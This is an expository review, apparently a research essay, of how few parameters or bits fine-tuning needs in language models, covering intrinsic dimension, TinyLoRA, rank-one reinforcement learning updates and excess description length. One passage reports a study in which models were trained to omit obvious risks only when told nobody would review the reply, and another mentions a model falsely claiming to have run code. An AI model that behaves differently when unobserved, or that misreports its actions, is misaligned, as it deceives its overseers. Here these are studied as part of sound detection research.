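To compare model sizes, Aghajanyan and colleagues measured d90 on MRPC in publicly available models from eight families: BERT, RoBERTa, BART, Electra, Albert, XLNet, T5 and XLM-R. Models with more parameters tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, and other datasets showed the same trend. The abstract describes this as a comparison after "a fixed number of pre-training updates", but the models differed in training text, objectives and length of training. A proper test would require training models of many sizes in the same way, and the researchers did not have the resources to do so.

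In the table of four models, RoBERTa-Base has a lower dimension than BERT-Large on both tasks, even though BERT-Large is nearly three times its size, so here better pretraining outweighs size. Within each family, the larger model has a lower dimension, but the size of the drop varies widely. Going from BERT-Base to BERT-Large cuts the SAID figure almost sevenfold on QQP but only by about a third on MRPC. RoBERTa-Large needs less than a quarter as many directions as RoBERTa-Base on MRPC, while on QQP the difference is a single 16% step.

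The more recent *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* gives some support to the size trend within one model family. It describes fine-tuning three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on as few as 29 worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting unseen solutions of the same kind. Because the experiment restricts the number of examples rather than the number of directions, it is evidence about ease of adaptation in general and doesn't measure d90.

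Size had almost no effect on the intrinsic dimension of Li and colleagues' randomly initialised digit classifiers. Extra parameters apparently lower the dimension only after pretraining. A larger model usually learns more from the same text, so size may lower the dimension mainly by improving pretraining. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it compares small image classifiers with language models. A direct test would measure the intrinsic dimension of untrained language models of several sizes on the same language task.

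### Two explanations for the falling curve

The RoBERTa checkpoints differed only in their pretrained weights; the architecture, fine-tuning examples and task stayed the same. If fine-tuning from a later checkpoint takes fewer directions, its weights must supply more of what the task requires, or at least make it easier to reach. A drop across checkpoints is therefore much better evidence that fine-tuning reuses pretrained information than a single low dimension, which might just reflect an easy task.

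Quite different changes inside the network could produce the same curve. Pretraining may gradually build a paraphrase detector, because news articles often restate their opening sentence further down, and a network that detects the restatement can fill in hidden words more accurately. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect this detector to the classification head.

Alternatively, pretraining may build an increasingly accurate representation of who did what in each sentence, but no mechanism that compares two sentences for equivalence. Fine-tuning would then have to build that mechanism, which would take fewer directions as the representations improved, because accurate representations are easier to compare. The dimension would fall throughout pretraining even though the mechanism essential to the task was still absent.

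Aghajanyan and colleagues argue that pretraining learns "generic and distributed enough representations of language" to make later tasks easy to learn. This does not require the model to contain a mechanism for each task, so their interpretation is closer to the view that pretraining provides useful parts than to the view that it provides finished mechanisms. Both views also fit the size trend, since a larger model may have more finished mechanisms or better parts.

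### Ten parameters, or ten thousand

The value of d90 describes performance at one threshold. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, looked at how performance rises as training adjusts more and more randomly chosen parameters. They measured how much of the gap between the pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version each number of parameters could close:

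gap recovered = (score − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

This avoids the difficulty with MRPC, since a model that gains nothing from training gets zero. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, model families and model sizes, and also for reasoning models. Donoway and colleagues treat the parameter counts as upper bounds, because fewer might be enough if they were chosen better.

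A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, fits the relation between parameters and recovery. Suppose the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the parameter count, and that 100 parameters recover half the gap and 10,000 recover 95%. Recovering 90% would then take about 3,100 parameters, and 99% about 130,000. The toy problem with ten sums had a sharp threshold at ten directions, but this curve has none, so the number of parameters that is enough for a given model and task depends on how much of the gap they must recover.

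Training very few parameters closes half of the gap, but what this shows about reuse depends on what that half consists of. A base model may lose many points because it rambles or presents its answer in the wrong form. In a later theoretical paper, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a model learns a format quickly and from little information, while the underlying capability can take much longer. To measure the capability, they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Where format accounts for much of the early recovery, the result with ten parameters shows how easily training can change the way a model answers, but it shows less about the model's ability to find the answer.

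### Which parameters to train

Training a randomly chosen parameter differs from training along a random direction, which changes weights throughout the model. Aghajanyan and colleagues note that selecting individual weights is the special case in which the projection contains only zeros and ones. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) does this by freezing all but a random subset of the pretrained weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Donoway as a co-author, instead draws the random parameters from the matrices A and B of a LoRA adapter.

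Changing one entry of B in a LoRA adapter adds a multiple of a whole row of A to one row of the weight matrix. In a matrix of width 4,096, this changes 4,096 weights at once, and one output then responds to a random mixture of all the inputs. Changing one pretrained weight affects only how one output responds to one input. An entry of A has no effect until the matching column of B has a nonzero entry. Counts of LoRA entries, pretrained weights and random directions therefore measure different things, even when the numbers are similar.

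The "Failure of Selective Training" in the title of Subramanian and colleagues' paper is specific to unusually large weights. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights improved OLMo-1B by 3.5 percentage points, but training anywhere from 100 to 8,192 of the large weights left both OLMo-1B and the larger OLMo-7B near chance. Training the neighbouring weights as well, up to 36,864 in total, did not help.

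The collapse looks like damage to the model rather than a shortage of parameters. Setting two of the critical weights to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13 to about 48,000. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only critical weights, more than a third of them moved by over 10% of their original value. The model kept improving on its training examples while its predictions on other text became far worse. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights worked, so the base model already had the information needed for the task.

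It is hard to say whether the random weights did as well as Donoway's curve suggests. LoRA raised OLMo-1B from 60.65% to 66.88% in one experiment but averaged 62.90% over ten runs in another. The random weights achieved a little over half of LoRA's gain by the first figure and exceeded it by the second. They were also tested in only one run.

*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) also finds no advantage in picking seemingly important parameters, though it measures forgetting instead. Qwen2.5-3B learned five tasks in sequence, with training limited to a tenth of the entries in LoRA's B matrices. In all seven runs, training random entries led to less forgetting of earlier tasks than training entries chosen by how strongly they affected the model's error. If adapting a model meant strengthening a few identifiable weights, targeting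 important ones should have helped, but a mechanism spread over many weights would still fit both results.

### Adding one skill and measuring again

RoBERTa's checkpoints differ in everything the model learned between them, so it is more informative to teach a model one particular skill and test whether later training then needs to add less information. Donoway and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment, using a measure called excess description length. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it learns from that example and subtract the finished model's loss on new examples. The sum of these differences estimates how many bits of generally useful information training has put into the model.

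Teaching the model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, reduced the information thresholds for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because the researchers know what the model learned beforehand, the link between the prior skill and the lower thresholds is causal. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that across arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, drawing out an existing capability generally takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. However, Donoway and colleagues warn that their measure does not show how an improvement came about, and that models with similar values may have very different internal representations.

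Kane and colleagues ran a comparable test on behaviours. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave in one way, such as leaving out obvious risks, but only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. Each had a control model that always behaved well. The researchers then fine-tuned all ten models on open examples of the bad behaviour, training only 5% of the parameters. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour afterwards showed it more strongly than its control. Neither model learned anything when the researchers trained too few parameters, and the gap between the two closed when they trained too many.

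The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but other researchers searched extensively and found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters achieved 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter for false claims about running code, but none of the effect for anger or hard drugs.

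A result with Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model prone to expressing distress in long conversations, makes it harder to use such counts to test for missing abilities. Training Gemma to express distress in ordinary replies took fewer parameters than training it to answer English questions in modern Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds. Those two habits required at least 25% of the adapter, yet Gemma can already do both when asked. A behaviour can take many parameters to train because it is far from what the model normally does, even if the model already has the ability. Kane and colleagues also limited training to 100 steps, so a high count may reflect slow learning.

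## Rank-one and thirteen-parameter updates, and why the training signal matters

RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 trained parameters to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) in a model with 7.6 billion, and the model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning each time. This worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse with the same number of parameters, so the size of the update a task needs depends partly on the kind of feedback used in training.

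### How TinyLoRA gets down to 13 numbers

Even at rank one, the lowest possible rank, ordinary LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. TinyLoRA needs far fewer because it does not have to learn any directions.

Like LoRA-XS, it keeps only the strongest channels of each pretrained matrix, in this case two, and connects them through a small grid. LoRA-XS would train all four entries of this grid. TinyLoRA builds the grid from random ones, which it draws once and never changes, and trains only the amount of each:

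W = W₀ + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ) × Vᵀ

Each P is a fixed random grid, and v is the list of u trained numbers. The last step is to make several matrices share the same v. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 196 matrices of the relevant kinds, seven in each of 28 layers, so one number per matrix would make 196 trained parameters. If about 15 matrices share each number, the total falls to 13, and if all the matrices share one, the whole update has a single trained parameter. Training can then set only the size and sign of a fixed random change, but accuracy still rose by four or five percentage points.

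TinyLoRA's update can only recombine directions that each matrix already has, so its success is better evidence than ordinary LoRA's that fine-tuning reuses the pretrained weights. As with LoRA-XS, however, the new combinations could produce a computation the base model never performed, especially with 196 matrices changing at once.

Morris and colleagues also tried keeping more channels per matrix. Accuracy improved slightly when they went from one channel to two, then got worse as they added more. They suspect that the extra channels made the few trained numbers harder to optimise. If so, the number of parameters needed depends on how easily training finds a solution as well as on whether one exists.

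### What 13 numbers achieve

The school problems come from GSM8K, a widely used set with 7,500 training questions. In each of three passes through the set, the model wrote four answers per question and earned a reward for each answer that exactly matched the correct one. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for every update size and kept the best, averaged over three runs. They repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

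How much the model gained is less clear, because the paper gives two scores for the untrained 7B model. The score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table, which lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. The table's untrained scores come from another paper, so a different prompt or grading procedure may explain the discrepancy, but the 76% in the text may also be the 3B model's score, quoted by mistake.

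| Training | Accuracy | Gain if the start was 76% | Gain if the start was 88.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 13 numbers | 91% | +15 | +2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, 120 numbers | 95% | +19 | +6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 13 numbers | 83% | +7 | −5.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 120 numbers | 84% | +8 | −4.2 |

If the higher starting point is right, training 13 numbers improves the model only a little, and supervised fine-tuning makes it worse. The difference between the two kinds of training is 8 points with 13 numbers and 11 points with 120, whichever starting point is right. The paper also names the model inconsistently. The abstract calls it the 8B size of Qwen2.5, but another passage reports 94.7% with 13 numbers for Qwen3-8B.

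Harder problems leave more room for improvement. Morris and colleagues trained the 7B model on 8,523 difficult questions and tested it on six mathematics tests. Its average score was 40.3% without training, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after full training. Training 13 parameters therefore gave about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%. Nearly two thirds of the 13-parameter improvement comes from two competitions, AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 questions, so a few lucky answers could shift the average noticeably. On the larger MATH500 test, training 13 parameters gave 10 of the 13.6 points gained by full training.

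The 3B model gained much less from an update of about the same size. Training 16 numbers raised its average from 32.7% to 37.1%, which is 29% of the gain from full training. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance. Aghajanyan and colleagues had found a similar trend, but in models that differed in many ways besides size.

Meta's Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. When Morris and colleagues trained 100 parameters in 3B models, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama 60%. With fewer than five parameters, Llama hardly improved at all. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining data contained problems similar to those in the tests. If so, the 13-parameter update may work partly by helping the model retrieve memorised solutions. The model would still be reusing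 existing information, but this would be weak evidence of a dormant ability to reason.

Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Longer answers often help with mathematics because the model can work through more steps. In their experiments, which covered only mathematics, larger updates tended to produce both longer answers and higher rewards.

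### At most one bit per answer

The AI company Thinking Machines had already found that rank-one LoRA could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning (*LoRA Without Regret*, 2025). Its experiments included training Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. The company chose Llama because Qwen's developers had added pretraining data to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

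The explanation it gives starts from how little a right-or-wrong reward can convey. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Training compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and the difference is called the advantage. The contribution of one answer to the update is then

contribution = advantage × direction that makes the answer more likely

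The direction depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, and one could calculate it without knowing whether the answer was right. All the information about correctness therefore has to come through the advantage. If the reward is one or zero and the model is right with probability p, each answer's reward provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This is one bit when the model is right half the time, about 0.08 bits when it is right once in a hundred attempts, and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

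Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 answers each, so the rewards provided at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-one LoRA for the same model has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much. This limit applies to policy gradient methods, and other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more information from each answer.

A worked solution contains far more information than a reward. A language model's error on ordinary text is around one bit per token, so a solution of a thousand tokens might take about a thousand bits to memorise. Most of those bits describe details unrelated to getting the right answer, such as the order of the steps or whether a sentence begins with "so" or "therefore". Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the whole solution, and Morris and colleagues think this is why it needs updates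 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well as reinforcement learning.

The argument explains why 3 million parameters are plenty, but not why 13 are enough. In the GSM8K experiment, the model wrote 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 answers, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold only 208 bits, less than 1/400 of that limit, so the rest of the explanation must lie in the base model and the task.

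Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary supervised fine-tuning in that the model trains on its own writing. On-policy distillation helps test whether this matters, because it gives the model detailed feedback on text it wrote itself. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this method in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning and many adjustable parameters. A student with a TinyLoRA update then wrote answers, and the teacher provided a training signal for every token.

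On mathematics problems, the students earned training rewards about 10% higher than models that learned directly from right-or-wrong rewards for the same number of steps. They also kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy across mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, so small updates can work outside mathematics too. If small updates failed simply because the signal contained too much information, the students should have done badly. The number of bits in the signal is probably less important than how far the training text is from what the model would write anyway.

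Reinforcement learning gets little training signal when all the answers in a group get the same score, because every advantage is then zero. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose failures in computer systems used for AI. On the hard questions, the base model scored 0.311. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples raised the score to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning, a very short run, raised it only to 0.314. Sixty steps of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning brought no detectable improvement on the same kinds of problems. The remaining errors were mostly identical from one attempt to the next, which probably left few differences in score to learn from. Small updates from reinforcement learning are therefore evidence about tasks on which the base model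 already succeeds some of the time.

### One direction per matrix after full training

LoRA restricts the rank of the update before training starts. Another approach is to train every weight and then see how much of the update the model needs. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They split the update to each matrix into channels, kept only the strongest channel, scaled it up to the size of the original update, and added it to the base model. These channels come from the update, whereas TinyLoRA takes its channels from the pretrained matrix.

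The resulting models kept 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance on average. This figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes what the base model could already do. For example, if training raised a model's accuracy from 40% to 55%, keeping 99.17% of the final accuracy would mean keeping about 97% of the gain. That is still remarkable for an update that keeps only one channel in each matrix.

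Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation showed no such pattern and needed many more channels to keep their gains. Their updates were also ten to a hundred times larger. In the reinforcement learning models, the strongest channel was enough for most of the gain, but several weaker channels also improved reasoning considerably when Cai and colleagues used them without it. Keeping one channel per matrix still leaves hundreds of channels across the model, and these could easily belong to several mechanisms.

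Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, asked what the rest of the update does. Every ten steps of reinforcement learning, they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest channel, scaled up as before, and resumed training. They tried this with a Qwen model on number puzzles and a Llama model on GSM8K. Training rewards were much lower than in ordinary reinforcement learning, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly lower. Much of what they removed had apparently improved performance on the training problems without helping on others. They call this implicit reward overfitting.

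Discarding the other channels lowered scores outside mathematics. When Ye and colleagues kept only the strongest channel of the finished model Qwen2.5-7B-R1, its score fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on a safety test and from 78.2% to 74.6% on following instructions. They conclude that the weaker channels preserve these abilities. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the model training started from, scored 78.3% and 78.7% with no update. The drops may therefore come from enlarging the strongest channel, which would also enlarge its side effects. The rest of the update may normally offset those effects.

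Ye and colleagues also compared the strongest channel from full training with a separately trained rank-one LoRA. Overall, the two changes had almost nothing in common, although their output directions matched better than their input directions. Since rank-one LoRA works about as well as full training in Thinking Machines' experiments, more than one rank-one change probably improves reasoning. Finding one that works therefore does not identify a particular existing mechanism as the one that fine-tuning reweights.

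### Few weights changed, almost every direction affected

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported an apparently conflicting result in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared the weights of published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% were unchanged, depending on the model. Yet in the four models for which they report the rank of the updates, it averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible.

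A sparse update changes few weights but can still have full rank. For example, an update to only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix changes 4,096 of nearly 16.8 million entries, or 0.02%. Each of those entries acts on a different direction, so the update has rank 4,096.

The same example shows how one channel can account for most of the gain in reasoning even though the rank is nearly full. Suppose the first diagonal entry of the update is 10 and the rest are 1. The rank is still 4,096, because rank counts every channel with any strength at all. The strongest channel is ten times as strong as any other, but its share of the update's total squared size is only

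10² / (10² + 4,095 × 1²) ≈ 2.4%

Multiplying this channel by about 6.5 would make it as large as the whole update. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in real updates, where one channel stood out but the many weaker ones together made up almost all of the update's squared size. They note that without the rescaling, the strongest channel would be too small to have much effect. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues and of Cai and colleagues are compatible because the former counted channels, while the latter measured how well a model reasons with only one of them enlarged.

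Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which a weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so rounding may erase a smaller change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that raising the learning rate made most of the sparsity vanish, and they cite other work in which storing the weights in 32 bits had a similar effect. Rounding can't be the only cause, because the training software keeps more precise copies of the weights, in which small changes can accumulate. Some weights must therefore receive consistently tiny changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a system that uses the sparsity of the stored changes to reduce the data that computers exchange during reinforcement learning.

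How many weights training changes depends partly on how close the training text is to what the model would write, which also matters for the small TinyLoRA updates. Mukherjee and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of its weights unchanged. Preference training, in which a model learns to favour one given answer over another, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. So reinforcement learning is not the only method that produces sparse updates, and it does so largely because the model learns from its own answers.

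Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the weights that contribute most to a pretrained matrix's strongest channels. Training only those weights worked worse than training any other selection they tried. This seems to conflict with TinyLoRA, which works even though it changes only combinations of the strongest channels. The results are compatible if reinforcement learning normally finds solutions elsewhere but can also find some among the strongest channels when restricted to them. The two experiments also don't directly test each other, because selecting individual weights is a different restriction from recombining whole channels.

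In another experiment, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rotated the weights in some layers without changing the model's outputs. Before the rotation, separate training runs tended to change many of the same weights. Afterwards, the overlap in those layers fell to chance level. Which weights change therefore depends heavily on how the pretrained network happens to represent its computations, so a list of changed weights is a poor guide to which mechanisms fine-tuning uses.

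### Same model, same problems, different worked solutions

Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same GSM8K problems with 14 styles of worked solution, varying only the style, and recorded how many LoRA parameters the model needed with each style to reach 63% accuracy on the training problems. These LoRA parameter counts are not comparable with counts of random directions.

| Solutions in the training data | LoRA parameters needed | Average test accuracy |
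|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 million | 7.2% |
| Answer with filler text | 2,730 million | 8.2% |
| One or two sentences of explanation | 3.9 million | 32.6% |
| The same, but half with wrong reasoning | 2,730 million | 20.6% |
| Unrestricted explanation from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 42.0% |
| A program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46.2% |

Across the 14 styles, those that needed fewer parameters almost always led to higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (0.75 in the smaller Gemma-3 1B). Length was a poor predictor of accuracy, and the number of parameters needed stayed in the billions with filler text, so the content of the explanation must matter. Wrong reasoning in half the examples raised the number about 700-fold, presumably because the model could not fit the data with one consistent method and had to memorise exceptions.

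On a set of visual and pattern puzzles, such as counting rectangles and continuing number sequences, training on answers alone, without explanations, needed the fewest parameters (about 400,000) and gave the best results. The number of parameters needed therefore depends on whether the style of solution used in training suits the task.

All the counts in the table start from the same base model, with the same mechanisms. If the count measured how many mechanisms the model had for solving word problems, rewriting the solutions could not change it from 1.5 million to 5.2 billion. A defender of the reuse argument could reply that the different solutions require different abilities. To give the answer immediately, the model has to do all the arithmetic before writing anything, and it may have no mechanism for that. When it explains its steps, it can do one small calculation at a time, using mechanisms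 it already has. This is plausible, but it would mean that the count measures how hard it is to get a particular behaviour from the model, not how many mechanisms the model contains.

The measured dimension depends on the training objective as well as the model, task and training data. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, training 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy when the model learned from rewards, while training 120 gave only 84% when it learned from worked solutions. Comparisons can still be useful when only one of these factors changes. Across the RoBERTa checkpoints, for example, a falling dimension showed that further pretraining had made the tasks easier to learn. But we can't use a single value, however low, to count the mechanisms a model already has.

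## The argument that a small update carries too little information to build a mechanism

A more careful version of the reuse argument counts bits instead of parameters. Its most striking example is the 13-parameter update that Morris and colleagues trained, with which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 91% of the GSM8K problems. At 16 bits per parameter, it takes up 208 bits. The argument has four steps:

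1. The update takes very few bits to write down, in this case 208.
2. Without the model, a program that did equally well would take a great many bits.
3. Most of the information the task requires therefore comes from the pretrained weights.
4. The mechanism that solves the problems was therefore already in the model, and fine-tuning only brought it into use.

Good evidence supports the first three steps. The fourth is a claim about what happens inside the network, and a bit count is not enough to support it.

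### What the 208 bits leave out

In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues treated a small update as a compressed description of a task. Anyone with the base model can rebuild the fine-tuned one from the trained numbers and a random seed. On this view, pretraining provides a "compression framework" for language tasks, and a better pretrained model should need fewer bits to describe the average task.

Their experiments count parameters, but the number of bits also depends on how precisely each parameter is stored. The 207 numbers for paraphrase recognition take 3,312 bits at 16 bits each and 6,624 at 32. In principle, a single number with enough decimal places could encode any message. The figure of 208 bits avoids this problem because it includes the precision.

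The 208-bit figure does not include the instructions for using the 13 numbers. A program that applies the update has to find the strongest channels of each pretrained matrix, generate the fixed random grids and work out which matrices share which number. In similar experiments by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the Python scripts take between about 2,000 and 8,400 bits, not counting standard software libraries. A complete description of the update would therefore probably take several thousand bits. But the same script would work for a task unrelated to mathematics, so almost everything specific to school problems has to be in the 208 bits.

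The work of finding the update doesn't add to its length either. The model wrote 90,000 answers during training, but whatever it learned from them had to end up in the 13 numbers, so it is fair to leave the answers out of the count for this argument.

### What the task would take without the model

The second premise is harder to test, because nobody knows how to find the shortest program that solves school mathematics problems without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure its length, C(T, δ). They can only put a ceiling on it, since a program could always include a copy of the model:

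C(T, δ) ≤ C(T, δ | θ) + bits needed to store θ + a small constant

The model's weights, θ, number about 7.6 billion in Qwen2.5-7B and take up about 122 billion bits at 16 bits each. This upper limit is high enough for the premise to be true, but it does not prove that the task needs anywhere near that many bits.

The best evidence comes from a control experiment with random weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues took Olmo3-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, and looked for programs that would make it solve GSM8K problems. Their best program scored 67.6% when they started from the pretrained weights and 1.1% when they started from random weights in the same architecture. On IFEval, which checks whether replies obey rules such as "use only lowercase", the scores were 68.5% and 26.6%. A reply can follow some of these rules without making sense, which may be why the random network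 did better on IFEval than on GSM8K.

The architecture, software and fine-tuning data were the same in both cases, so the pretrained weights must account for the difference. This doesn't rule out a short program that could do the task alone. But it would be very surprising if a few kilobytes of code could interpret English word problems without a language model, so most people will accept the premise.

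*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models trained on controlled sets of facts, such as the capital of the United States, store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, Qwen's weights could hold about 15 billion bits, and the update's 13 parameters could hold 26. Even if the update used all 208 of its bits to store facts, it would have room for only about 20 facts, since picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits. School word problems rely on far more facts than that, from the number of days in a week to what happens to the price of a coat in a sale.

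### The price of a higher score

The third step, that most of the information comes from the pretrained weights, is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. In the original 2023 version, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training mainly teaches the model which format to use with people. Critics objected that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. In their version, a short program with access to the pretrained weights can reach a high score on many useful tasks that would be very complex without a model. They plot the best score they can find at each length rather than set a cut-off for "short" or "high".

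The programs adapt the model in one of three ways. Some contain a compressed prompt, which they unpack and place before each question. Others contain training examples, compressed using the model itself, and fine-tune the model on them at run time. The rest contain LoRA adapter weights. Prompts mostly gave the shortest useful programs and adapters the longest, with training examples in between.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. These results in some ways support the argument better than the 208-bit update does, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already solve at least three quarters of the GSM8K problems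 before training, so much of its 91% did not depend on the update.

Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of one photograph in a standard image collection. That program is 275 times as long as the 4,358-bit one and scored 6.2 points higher, and even the longest programs hardly improved on it. This helps explain a disagreement about the superficial alignment hypothesis. Lambert and other critics had pointed out that models keep improving with much more fine-tuning than the hypothesis seemed to allow. If the first points take few bits and the last ones take many, the supporters and the critics may both have described their experiments correctly.

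The first premise, that the update is small, has not been established for some models at high scores. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, did not reach its best score until the program was about 50 billion bits long, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program apparently contained a complete new set. The true minimum may be far lower, because a program can store the training examples and repeat the training, and by the paper's estimate the mathematics dataset takes only about 30 million bits. But nobody has shown that SmolLM3 can reach its best score with a small update.

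The results were very different after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easier to access. They also note that the post-training data included training material for both GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect. Some of the information that allowed the post-trained models' programs to be so short may have entered the weights during post-training.

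The same caution applies to the 208-bit update, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training. The small update is good evidence that the information was in the weights before Morris and colleagues updated them, but not that the model learned all of it from general text.

### Elicitation and teaching

Program length describes the finished update. To measure how much useful information goes in during training, Donoway and colleagues use the measure introduced earlier, excess description length (EDL). For n training examples, the formula is

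EDL = Σᵢ [ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*) ]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the model's average loss on new examples after training. Loss is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. An answer that the model gives a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and an answer that it gives a probability of one eighth takes 3.

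To explain why this measures information, Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice wants to send Bob her fine-tuned model. Bob has the same base model, training procedure and questions, but not the answers. Alice encodes the first answer using the model they share and sends it to him. They both train on it, which keeps their models identical, and she sends the next one. As the model improves, the answers take fewer bits to send, and at the end Bob has an exact copy of Alice's model. Only some of the information she sent will help with new questions. Donoway and colleagues measure that part by taking the total number of bits she sent and subtracting the bits that the finished model would still need to encode n new answers.

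If the training answers are random, the model may memorise all of them, but it does no better on new questions than it did before training, and the expected EDL is about zero.

A toy model shows how a tiny amount of information can have a large effect. A learner is considering eight equally likely rules and is shown a question to which each rule gives a different answer. The right answer has a probability of one eighth, so it carries 3 bits of information. It also rules out seven of the rules, so the learner answers every later question correctly. A pretrained model may be in a similar position when it reads "What is 2 + 2?", since "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. One example is enough to indicate which kind of answer the user wants, and the model does not have to learn to add. Fine-tuning that draws out an ability the model already has is called **elicitation**.

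In **teaching**, the model lacks the ability and has to learn its parts. Donoway and colleagues model this as a task with separate concepts, each of which the learner knows only after seeing an example of it. If there are 100 concepts, the learner still fails on about 90% of new questions after ten examples, so very little of what it has received counts as useful. The information gained per example rises as the learner covers more concepts, peaks at about 180 examples, and then falls because most new examples repeat concepts the learner has already seen. With elicitation, the gain per example falls from the start.

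*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) uses these patterns to distinguish elicitation from teaching in real language models. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. This agrees with the low parameter counts in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. Controlled experiments on the models' prior knowledge showed that it causes the difference between the patterns.

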